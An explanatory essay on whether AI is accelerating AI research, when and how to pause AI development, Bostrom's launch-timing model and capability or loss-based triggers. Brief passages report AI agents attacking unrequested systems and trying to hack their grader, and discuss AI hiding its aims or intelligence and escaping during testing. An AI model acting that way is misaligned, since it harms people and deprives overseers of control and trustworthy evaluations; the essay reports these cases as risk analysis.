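Algorithms must now improve 2.5 times as fast as before if computation used to supply a third of the growth, and three times as fast if it supplied half. Cotra widened her range from 2.5–3 to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The next brake is the supply of chips for experiments. Cotra assumed that researchers' labour and computation for experiments are about equally important to finding better algorithms, which in a standard economic formula means

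rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computation for experiments)

If computation stays fixed, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. After allowing for that, Cotra guessed that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. That would be better than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams lose time to coordination.

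Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. It is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but that agreement shouldn't count for much. After Anthropic's spring survey put the gain at fourfold, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question staff had been given and how long they had spent answering it. METR (2026) concluded in May that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

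### When some of the work can't go faster

The square-root formula has no upper limit. With enough extra labour, researchers can make up for any shortage of chips, for instance by choosing their experiments more carefully. If some steps can't go any faster, however, there is a limit, which programmers know as *Amdahl's law*:

speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

Here *f* is the fraction of the original time spent on steps AI can't speed up, and *k* is the factor by which AI speeds up everything else.

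A research project might take ten weeks without AI, eight for programming and analysis and two for training a model. If AI makes the programming and analysis ten times as fast, they take 0.8 weeks and the whole project takes 2.8. Research is then only 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the programming and analysis instantly, the project would still take two weeks because of the training.

| Share of work that stays at its old speed | Overall speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | If the rest is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
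|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

When half of the work can't go faster, doing the rest 100 times as fast instead of ten times as fast adds very little. Finding a way to speed up the slow half would help far more. At Anthropic, code review became the slowest step because people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But AI can review code too, so this may not slow researchers for long, while training runs are harder to shorten without more chips.

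The two formulas give very different forecasts. If AI multiplies labour by a hundred and the supply of chips stays the same, discoveries come ten times as fast under the square-root formula. Under Amdahl's law, they never come more than twice as fast if half of the work can't be sped up. The dispute about how quickly AGI would follow automated research is largely about which formula is more accurate.

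### From the Automated Coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the loop from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. In January 2026, the group's median dates for AGI were about one year after the Automated Coder in Kokotajlo's forecast and about three years after it in Lifland's. The gaps were about the same in April. The gap to superintelligence, a higher standard than AGI, is longer. In August the group began to include in the simulation the time it takes to train a new model with an improved algorithm, which made very short gaps less likely.

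The gap exists because writing code is only part of AI research. Wiblin argues in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that as AI takes over the programming, staff spend less of their time on it, and the remaining work may include long, messy tasks that AI masters many years later. METR's November tests found some of these weaknesses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models failed to design useful tests for METR's staff and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

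In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They also expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so they think the rest of office work is about as likely as not to follow automated research within a year or so.

Physical work may take much longer. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks how many years of ordinary progress would happen each calendar year in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics if AI did all of their scientists' intellectual work. She suspects that many people who expect AGI soon, but aren't very worried about it, think AI would still take a long time to transform the physical world. AI could design a better robot hand in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build it and test it on real shirts. Automating AI research early could therefore bring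 most on-screen abilities forward by years and physical ones by much less, which would widen the existing gap between them.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

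The main published measurement of acceleration uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the measured acceleration isn't real.

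Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The results for the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos came out, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but as Mowshowitz points out, the newer internal models don't fit that explanation.

METR was confident that training computation hadn't grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. It was much less sure how much of the acceleration AI had caused, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still couldn't make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

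Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts of future models. The public evidence is therefore reasonably good on whether the models are improving faster, but weak on whether AI is the cause and whether the acceleration will continue. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job at Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that person's work.

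In the redacted public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public wording is strictly accurate for that figure, but without the redacted details, most readers would probably have imagined a lower one.

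### Figures from other companies

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would be leading its research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic's estimates rely on ratings from its own models, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

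Even if the 26% figure is right, it can't by itself explain a doubling of progress. If Claude finished a quarter of the work instantly and people did everything else at their old speed, research would go only 1.33 times as fast. Either AI also greatly speeds up the work that people lead, or METR's estimate is too high.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's November report, gives the rates at which its agents finish tasks without help: 46% for research tasks of two to four hours, 79% for monitoring training runs, and only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's staff evidently find AI useful, but these figures don't show how much faster its models are improving. An agent that fails on half its tasks may save very little time, because somebody has to find the failures.

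Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

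Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The situation may have changed since October, or he may have been using the term loosely for any help from AI. The October finding deserves more weight because the company supported it with measurements.

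### Early acceleration or better tools

Many forecasters took METR's report as a sign that the loop is already speeding up. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI progress to follow existing trends, now predicts very rapid progress very soon. On this reading, a twofold acceleration is an early stage of a much larger one, because AI has so far taken over mainly programming and routine experiments, and progress will speed up again when it learns to choose which experiments to run.

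Others expect ordinary progress with better tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming autonomous or superintelligent. Kapoor told a reporter that he wasn't surprised by models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks. If those tasks stay hard for models, AI will speed up the parts of research that a computer can check, people will do the rest at human speed, and the pace of research will level off.

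A twofold acceleration is consistent with both readings. In the table above, a company that can speed up only half of its research levels off near a twofold speedup. Under the square-root formula, the same company might reach a twofold speedup this year and a fourfold one the next.

The pace of progress over the next year should help show whether AI research has entered a self-reinforcing loop or the speed-up has levelled off. If Anthropic's models improve three or four times as fast as they used to, it will be hard to argue that the speed-up has levelled off. Steady progress at twice the old pace would be harder to interpret, because AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain it as new ideas get harder to find. A fall back towards the old pace would count strongly against the loop, unless it only reflected benchmarks reaching their ceiling. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks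 are increasingly saturated.

Tests of AI's judgement would help too, since the better-tools reading depends on that judgement staying poor. If METR's staff start using evaluations that AI designed, one of the main reasons to expect a plateau will be weaker. DeepMind's progress would also be useful evidence, because the company has plenty of computation and AI already writes most of its code. If its index keeps rising at a steady rate for another year, the acceleration at Anthropic may have causes that don't apply to the whole industry.

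The most direct test would be to take away either the people or the AI. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) counts AI research as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25%. No company will try that, but one could withhold AI from a random selection of projects and compare their progress with the rest. But heavy users of AI were already reluctant to join METR's experiment with programmers, and researchers who believe AI makes them ten times as fast would probably be even less willing.

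Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil discussed the two readings on a podcast in November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that they agreed on more than he had expected, including that even Erdil's probability is high enough to need a plan. Their predictions for 2027 are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed.

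## When to begin a pause if the date is uncertain

A *pause* is a halt or limit on the development of more capable AI, by one company, one country or many. Anyone who wants one has to choose a starting date without knowing when AI will become dangerous. If the pause starts too late, the dangerous system will already exist. Starting too early means that people give up useful technology for little benefit, and they may refuse to pause again when it matters more.

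### Pausing now or later

Many people who worry about AI want a pause eventually, but not yet. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, listed their reasons in 2026 and argued against them. People who favor waiting expect a later pause to achieve more, because safety researchers would have more advanced models to study and to use in their work. They think political willingness to pause is limited, so a few months used now would be unavailable later. They fear that if nothing terrible seemed close during the pause, the public would turn against AI safety, especially if the economy had suffered. They also don't think today's models are dangerous.

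Grace thinks the opposite is at least as likely on every point. Nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment a pause becomes necessary, so models would keep improving while governments arranged one. A first pause would make a second one easier, because it would create the machinery for pausing and show that pausing is possible, which many potential supporters doubt. Grace believes the public already dislikes AI and would become more active after seeing that institutions can control it. Some models already seem somewhat dangerous to her, and she thinks waiting until everybody is sure would take much too long.

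Readers disagreed about whether an early pause would be useful practice for a later one. One thought the world might be less prepared for a pandemic than it was in 2020, because the measures against Covid created lasting, organised opposition. Others replied that governments had also learned how to produce vaccines quickly, and that a halt to AI research would disturb daily life far less than a lockdown. Another reader was about evenly split on whether an early pause would make a later one more likely. That seems reasonable, since if the early pause passed without visible danger, some people would conclude that it had worked and others that it had been pointless.

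### A model of the choice

In this illustrative model, which uses invented numbers, AI becomes dangerous at an unknown time *T*. A pause is worth 1 if it takes effect in the last two years before *T*, when researchers have advanced models to study, 0.5 if it takes effect earlier, and 0 if it takes effect at *T* or later.

Suppose *T* is equally likely to be anywhere from one to nine years away. A pause that takes effect in year 1 is worth 1 if the danger arrives in the next two years and 0.5 if it arrives in the six years after that. Its expected value is (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/8, or 0.625, and every year of waiting lowers that value. If forecasters could narrow the range to between four and six years, waiting until year 4 would be best.

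| Pause takes effect in | Danger 1 to 9 years away | Danger 4 to 6 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Year 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Year 4 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Year 5 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Year 7 | 0.25 | 0 |

Waiting therefore pays when forecasts are sharp. If *f*(*t*) is the probability density of the danger arriving at time *t*, delaying the pause slightly beyond time *s* pays only when

0.5 × *f*(*s* + 2) > *f*(*s*)

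A short delay loses the full value of the pause if the danger arrives right away, and gains half of it if the danger arrives two years later. Delaying is therefore worthwhile only while the danger is more than twice as likely to arrive in two years' time as now. For a bell-curve forecast with a standard deviation of σ years, the best time to start is 1 + 0.35σ² years before the expected date. Someone who expects the danger in ten years, with a standard deviation of one year, can wait more than eight and a half years. If the standard deviation is five years, the pause should take effect within a few months.

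Real forecasts are at least that wide. The LEAP experts give AGI about the same chance of arriving in each year until 2050, so the rule implies that even they should want a pause today. That is hard to accept, because the world might have to hold the pause for decades before the danger would have arrived. This result follows from the model's assumption that holding a pause has no drawbacks.

### Costs that could reverse the result

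Suppose each year between the start of the pause and *T* loses some benefit, such as medicines that AI would have helped to find. If the danger is one to nine years away, it is better to wait beyond year 1 if the yearly loss exceeds a sixteenth of the value of a well-timed pause. If the yearly loss is a tenth of that value, the best time to start is year 4. If the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next fifty years, the threshold for waiting falls to one hundredth. People who expect AGI late can therefore have a good reason to wait even if their forecasts are vague.

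The cost depends on what the pause forbids. A ban on training larger models would leave today's models in use, and companies would probably take years to exploit them fully. The cost also depends on how bad the danger is, because costs in the model are relative to the value of a well-timed pause. If such a pause would prevent human extinction, a sixteenth of its value is enormous.

An early pause could also do harm, for example by using up the public's patience. If that makes an early pause worth −0.2 instead of 0.5, starting in year 1 scores only 0.1, while starting in year 7 still scores 0.25. Grace and the people she criticises disagree mainly about whether an early pause is harmful or just less useful than a late one. If it is just less useful, a wide forecast favours starting early, unless maintaining the pause has large drawbacks, but waiting is better if an early pause prevents a better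 one later.

Waiting also looks better if there will be a clear warning. A plan to pause at the first warning scores 1 if the warning comes in the last two years, with enough time left to act, and 0 if no warning comes. With the wider forecast, this plan beats a pause in year 1 only if the chance of a timely warning is above 62.5%.

The campaign group PauseAI wants an international pause now. The group's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to treat an uncertain deadline as if it will fall on the earliest possible date. This advice is right for the wider forecast in the table as long as maintaining a pause has only minor downsides. But somebody who followed it literally would have stopped AI research decades ago, because there was always a tiny chance of a sudden breakthrough.

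### How quickly a pause could start

The dates in the table are when a pause takes effect. The decision has to come earlier by the *lead time*, the delay between deciding to pause and the pause taking effect. Uncertainty about the lead time can remove much of the benefit of a precise forecast. Suppose again that the danger is four to six years away, and the lead time is equally likely to be one, two or three years. Deciding in year 2 then scores 0.75 on average instead of 1, because the pause might not take effect until year 5. Deciding in year 1 gives the same average.

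In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can restrict AI. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's framework, which the government calls voluntary, is now a licensing system in practice.

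The June order limited the release of models but not their development. Some of Grace's readers, writing while it was in force, thought this was unhelpful or even harmful. A ban on release slightly reduces the incentive to build better models, but it also stops outside researchers from examining existing ones. One reader nevertheless took the order as evidence that the government could halt development at the big American companies almost as fast as it had restricted release, by telling them to stop and working out the details later.

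That seems plausible for an emergency, since only a few companies train the most advanced models. But the government would give such an order only after something had alarmed officials, and by then it might be too late. A preventive halt would need political support first. The Commerce Department also used an existing power, and a ban on training inside the United States would probably need a different one. The June order is therefore good evidence that a government can act within days, but weak evidence that it would act before the danger was obvious.

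International pauses would take much longer. One reader expected supporters to spend years persuading the public and officials, then work out how to track chips, then negotiate, probably fail and negotiate again. The eventual agreement might set a start date two years later. Governments can also take years to fully carry out a decision after announcing it. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors within days and passed a law that summer to close the rest, but the last ones ran until 2023. AI companies could comply sooner than German power companies did, because they wouldn't need to build a replacement for a training run before stopping it.

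### Bostrom's case for a late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make AI risk a serious subject, shocked some of his admirers by arguing for moving quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated. The condition is ordinary mortality, and about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and mostly asks which launch date would give them the longest and best lives.

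Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If the only options are to launch superintelligence today or never, and launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

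Any risk below 97% passes this test. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while safety research makes the launch less risky. In Bostrom's main timing model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a steady rate *r*. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ of 2.5% before the launch and *m*₁ of about 0.07% after a successful one. Average remaining life is longest if the launch happens after

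*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁))

years, or at once if the formula gives a negative number. It amounts to waiting as long as another year of safety research saves more lives than the delay costs. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by two percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, but 20% of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting costs about two points as well. With gains and losses so close, the best wait is only eight months.

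| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

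(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but a reader noticed that his formula gives 31.4.)

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. Waiting achieves nothing if safety research makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast.

Bostrom then makes three changes to the model. Discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the best wait, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. Assuming that life would be twice as good after the launch shortens it. He also allows for people's reluctance to gamble the years they already expect to have. With all three changes, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the launch then still has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

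### Fast at first, then slow

In the part of the paper most relevant to when to pause, Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is a deliberate delay after that. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then test the real system and use it as an assistant. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year indefinitely after that.

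On those numbers, the first sixteen months of Phase 2 cut the risk almost in half. At a Phase 1 rate of 5% a year, the same reduction would take more than twelve years. If AGI is five years away and safety improves at 5% a year until then, the best pause is about nine months for an initial risk of 20%, sixteen months for 50% and five years for 95%. If developers could also speed up Phase 1, doing so would often be the best choice in the model. With a 50% initial risk, developers in the model would do best to reach AGI immediately, pause for sixteen months, and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have.

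Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and doesn't recommend a fixed launch date. In his last model, developers don't know how risky their system is and test it repeatedly, launching sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Testing sometimes shortens the average wait and sometimes lengthens it, but it improves the expected outcome in every example, provided the people in charge act on the results.

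To follow this advice, somebody has to recognise when Phase 1 has ended. If OpenAI's president is right that his company has reached AGI, Bostrom's pause should begin now, but if the LEAP experts' median of 2050 is right, developers should move quickly for more than twenty years. Uneven progress makes the moment harder to spot. An AI that can do AI research but can't run an office may not count as AGI, and waiting for it to learn the rest could mean pausing after the most dangerous step.

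Amodei has said that if Anthropic had a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", everyone in Washington would know. The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees, arguing in *Full speed ahead!* that an AI with bad aims might hide them, or hide how intelligent it is. He adds that Anthropic's own research is among the evidence that models are starting to understand their situation well enough to do so.

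Bostrom's model also assumes that superintelligence can kill everyone only when somebody launches it, so researchers can study a finished system for years in complete safety. If it could escape or cause a disaster during testing, the start of Phase 2 would be among the most dangerous times, and the argument for hurrying towards it would be much weaker. Bostrom does consider that nearly finished AGI might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons. In his model, that danger threatens people only while they wait, so it shortens the best pause.

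### Criticism of Bostrom's assumptions

Most published criticism of Bostrom's paper concerns the decision to count only people alive now. Häggström cares about future generations and expects most people to reject the gamble at a far lower risk than is acceptable in Bostrom's model. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

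In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit noted that living people have wishes that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as wanting their children to be happy or the world not to end. Another reader argued that, by the paper's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this moral view as a whole and was working out what one part of a more complicated view implies. He left the risk to humanity's future for later work.

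That choice changes the result a lot. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to eleven years, and people can still expect to live about another thousand years.

Bostrom's formula also works for humanity as a whole if the 2.5% death rate is replaced with the yearly chance that some other disaster ends humanity. For simplicity, that chance is assumed to fall to zero after a successful launch. If it is 1% a year, the best wait, starting from the same 20% launch risk, is about eight years. If it is 0.1%, the best wait is 29 years, by which time the launch risk has fallen below 1%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and noted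 that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk.

Other critics question the benefits Bostrom expects from AGI. One pointed out that average lifespan would be no guide if only billionaires lived longer, and another that surviving humans might live in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. A third accused Bostrom of neglecting other ways to extend life. He agrees that a medical breakthrough would justify waiting longer. If AGI were available now with an 80% risk, cutting ordinary mortality to the level he expects after a successful launch would lengthen the best pause from 6 to 18 years. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap because his paper is about how long to wait.

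### One country or many

Grace describes people who want to wait because they worry about using up the few months available for a pause too soon. One of her readers pointed out that this limit usually applies to a pause by one company or country, which can last only as long as its lead over its rivals. Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that the current lead is a few months at most.

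A three-month pause scheduled in advance is nearly useless. If the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time from one to nine years from now, the pause has only a 3% chance of covering the moment when it would have arrived. A company with a small lead should therefore save its pause until it has strong evidence of danger. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an international pause, which could last for years. An international pause also takes the longest to arrange, so its supporters have to start work on it much earlier.

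A national pause that exempts the military could move AI development into secret programmes. It could also give the lead to a less cautious country, which is why PauseAI wants a treaty with sanctions and, in extreme cases, military enforcement. Bostrom worries that tight worldwide enforcement could become oppressive, and that it could become permanent because AI development couldn't continue anywhere else.

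A temporary pause gives researchers time to finish some safety work, which is easier when they have advanced models to study. An indefinite shutdown depends much less on having such models. In the earlier model, if an early pause is worth as much as a late one, waiting never helps unless maintaining the pause has serious drawbacks. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently demand a ban now while admitting that they don't know when superintelligence would arrive. They think an early launch would almost certainly be fatal, so they see little downside to delay. Bostrom counts everyone who dies during the delay, so he thinks every extra year needs a justification.

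PauseAI proposes an indefinite pause that would end when experts and the public broadly agree that developers know how to build advanced AI safely. The group would allow some approved training runs in the meantime. Bostrom doubts that people would find it easy to restart. He compares them to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who intends to go in but keeps putting it off.

Restarting AI development after a pause could be dangerous too. If chip performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause. AI could then advance in one large jump instead of several smaller ones. PauseAI proposes pausing the relevant improvements in chips as well, which would reduce the jump but require more governments and companies to agree before the pause could begin.

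## Tying a pause to measured capabilities instead of a date

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous may still agree on what to do once it reaches a certain level of capability. A *trigger* is a measured level of capability, agreed in advance, at which a pause or limit starts. Governments might decide now, for example, to halt larger training runs as soon as an AI can finish a month's programming by itself. The pause would then start sooner or later depending on how fast AI progresses, without anyone having to revise a forecast.

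### How much warning a trigger gives

A pause that depends on a trigger takes effect in time only if

*W* > *M* + *L*

*W* is the time between AI reaching the trigger and AI becoming dangerous, *M* is the time it takes to measure the ability and confirm the result, and *L* is the lead time governments need to stop training. If *M* is three months and *L* is nine, AI has to reach the trigger more than a year before it becomes dangerous.

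If the danger comes first, *W* is negative and the trigger is useless however fast governments act. Suppose that in 2023 a government wanted a trigger that would warn it before AI research was automated. Based on the AI Impacts survey, it could have chosen house wiring, which researchers expected AI to manage in 2040, two years before they expected it to write a good machine-learning paper. Machines still can't wire a house, but by Anthropic's estimate Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. AI research could therefore be fully automated before the trigger goes off.

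The earlier model of forecasting errors helps show when a trigger is better than a date. An error common to all capabilities doesn't upset a trigger, because it moves the trigger and the danger together, but errors that affect only one capability do upset it. Suppose forecasters expect the trigger two years before the danger, and measurement and lead time together take one year. The table compares the trigger with a plan to start preparing on a fixed date, two years before the danger is expected.

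| Common error | Separate error | Chance the fixed date is early enough | Chance the trigger is early enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3 years | 57% | 59% |
| 5 years | 6 months | 58% | 92% |

Triggering a pause when AI reaches a measured capability is much better than setting a date only if that capability advances together with the dangerous one. Forecasters have predicted the order of abilities fairly well within a field, so if the danger is automated AI research, a sensible trigger would be an easier kind of AI research.

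Faster progress also shortens the warning that a capability trigger gives. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index has risen 90% faster since April 2024. A trigger that would have given two years' warning at the old pace now gives just over one. Setting the trigger lower restores the lost time but makes the pause more likely to start years before it is needed.

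### Fire alarms and lesser incidents

Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay on fire alarms that no event will make everybody agree that AGI is close. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than a bell is, but when a bell rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

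Yudkowsky expected no clear signal that AGI was near. Each new achievement would alarm some people and seem irrelevant to others, and even the people doing the work might not know how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

A capability trigger is an attempt to agree on when to pause before there are signs of danger. It might not be enough, because the people who agreed to it could change their minds once the capability appeared. Aaronson's complaint that people keep choosing a new sign to wait for suggests that some would.

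The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that smaller accidents will come first and persuade people to act. The best example so far is an incident this summer involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow AI down. The other is AI's growing role in building its successors. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan.

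A harmless incident changed what some very powerful people say, which counts against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's argument. But Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. If he is right, the incident left enough time for a company to change its practices or a government to issue an emergency order, but not for countries to negotiate a treaty. There would also be no such warning from a system that hid its aims until it was strong enough, because it would not cause small accidents first.

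### Counting computation

Training computation is the easiest measure to turn into a rule. A common approximation for the number of operations in pretraining is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of words or word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and two trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer knows this figure before training begins, so a limit can prevent a model from being built, whereas a test can only assess one that exists. Outsiders can also check compliance to some extent, because the largest runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

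A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, then after three years a developer who obeys the limit can build a model that would once have taken 27 times as much computation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶ operations as its main reporting threshold. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less. A trigger at 10²⁶ operations would have given no warning of those models.

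### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, and it has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's loss figures and proposed using the measure to set shared safety standards. (He calls it log-perplexity, which is the same quantity.)

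His post proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross them until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI employees stressed afterwards that the proposal wasn't yet a specific rule.

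overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model, and would be about 50% in the range he is watching.

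Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. Anyone who had planned a pause around the old trend would have lost most of the warning they expected. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, as Toby Ord has suggested, because OpenAI measured all 13 models on a small set of data from its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this.

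Nobody knows which abilities appear at which loss. Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted where they would fall on OpenAI's graph, and Pachocki wrote that he doesn't know which abilities will come next. A limit at a loss of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger begins.

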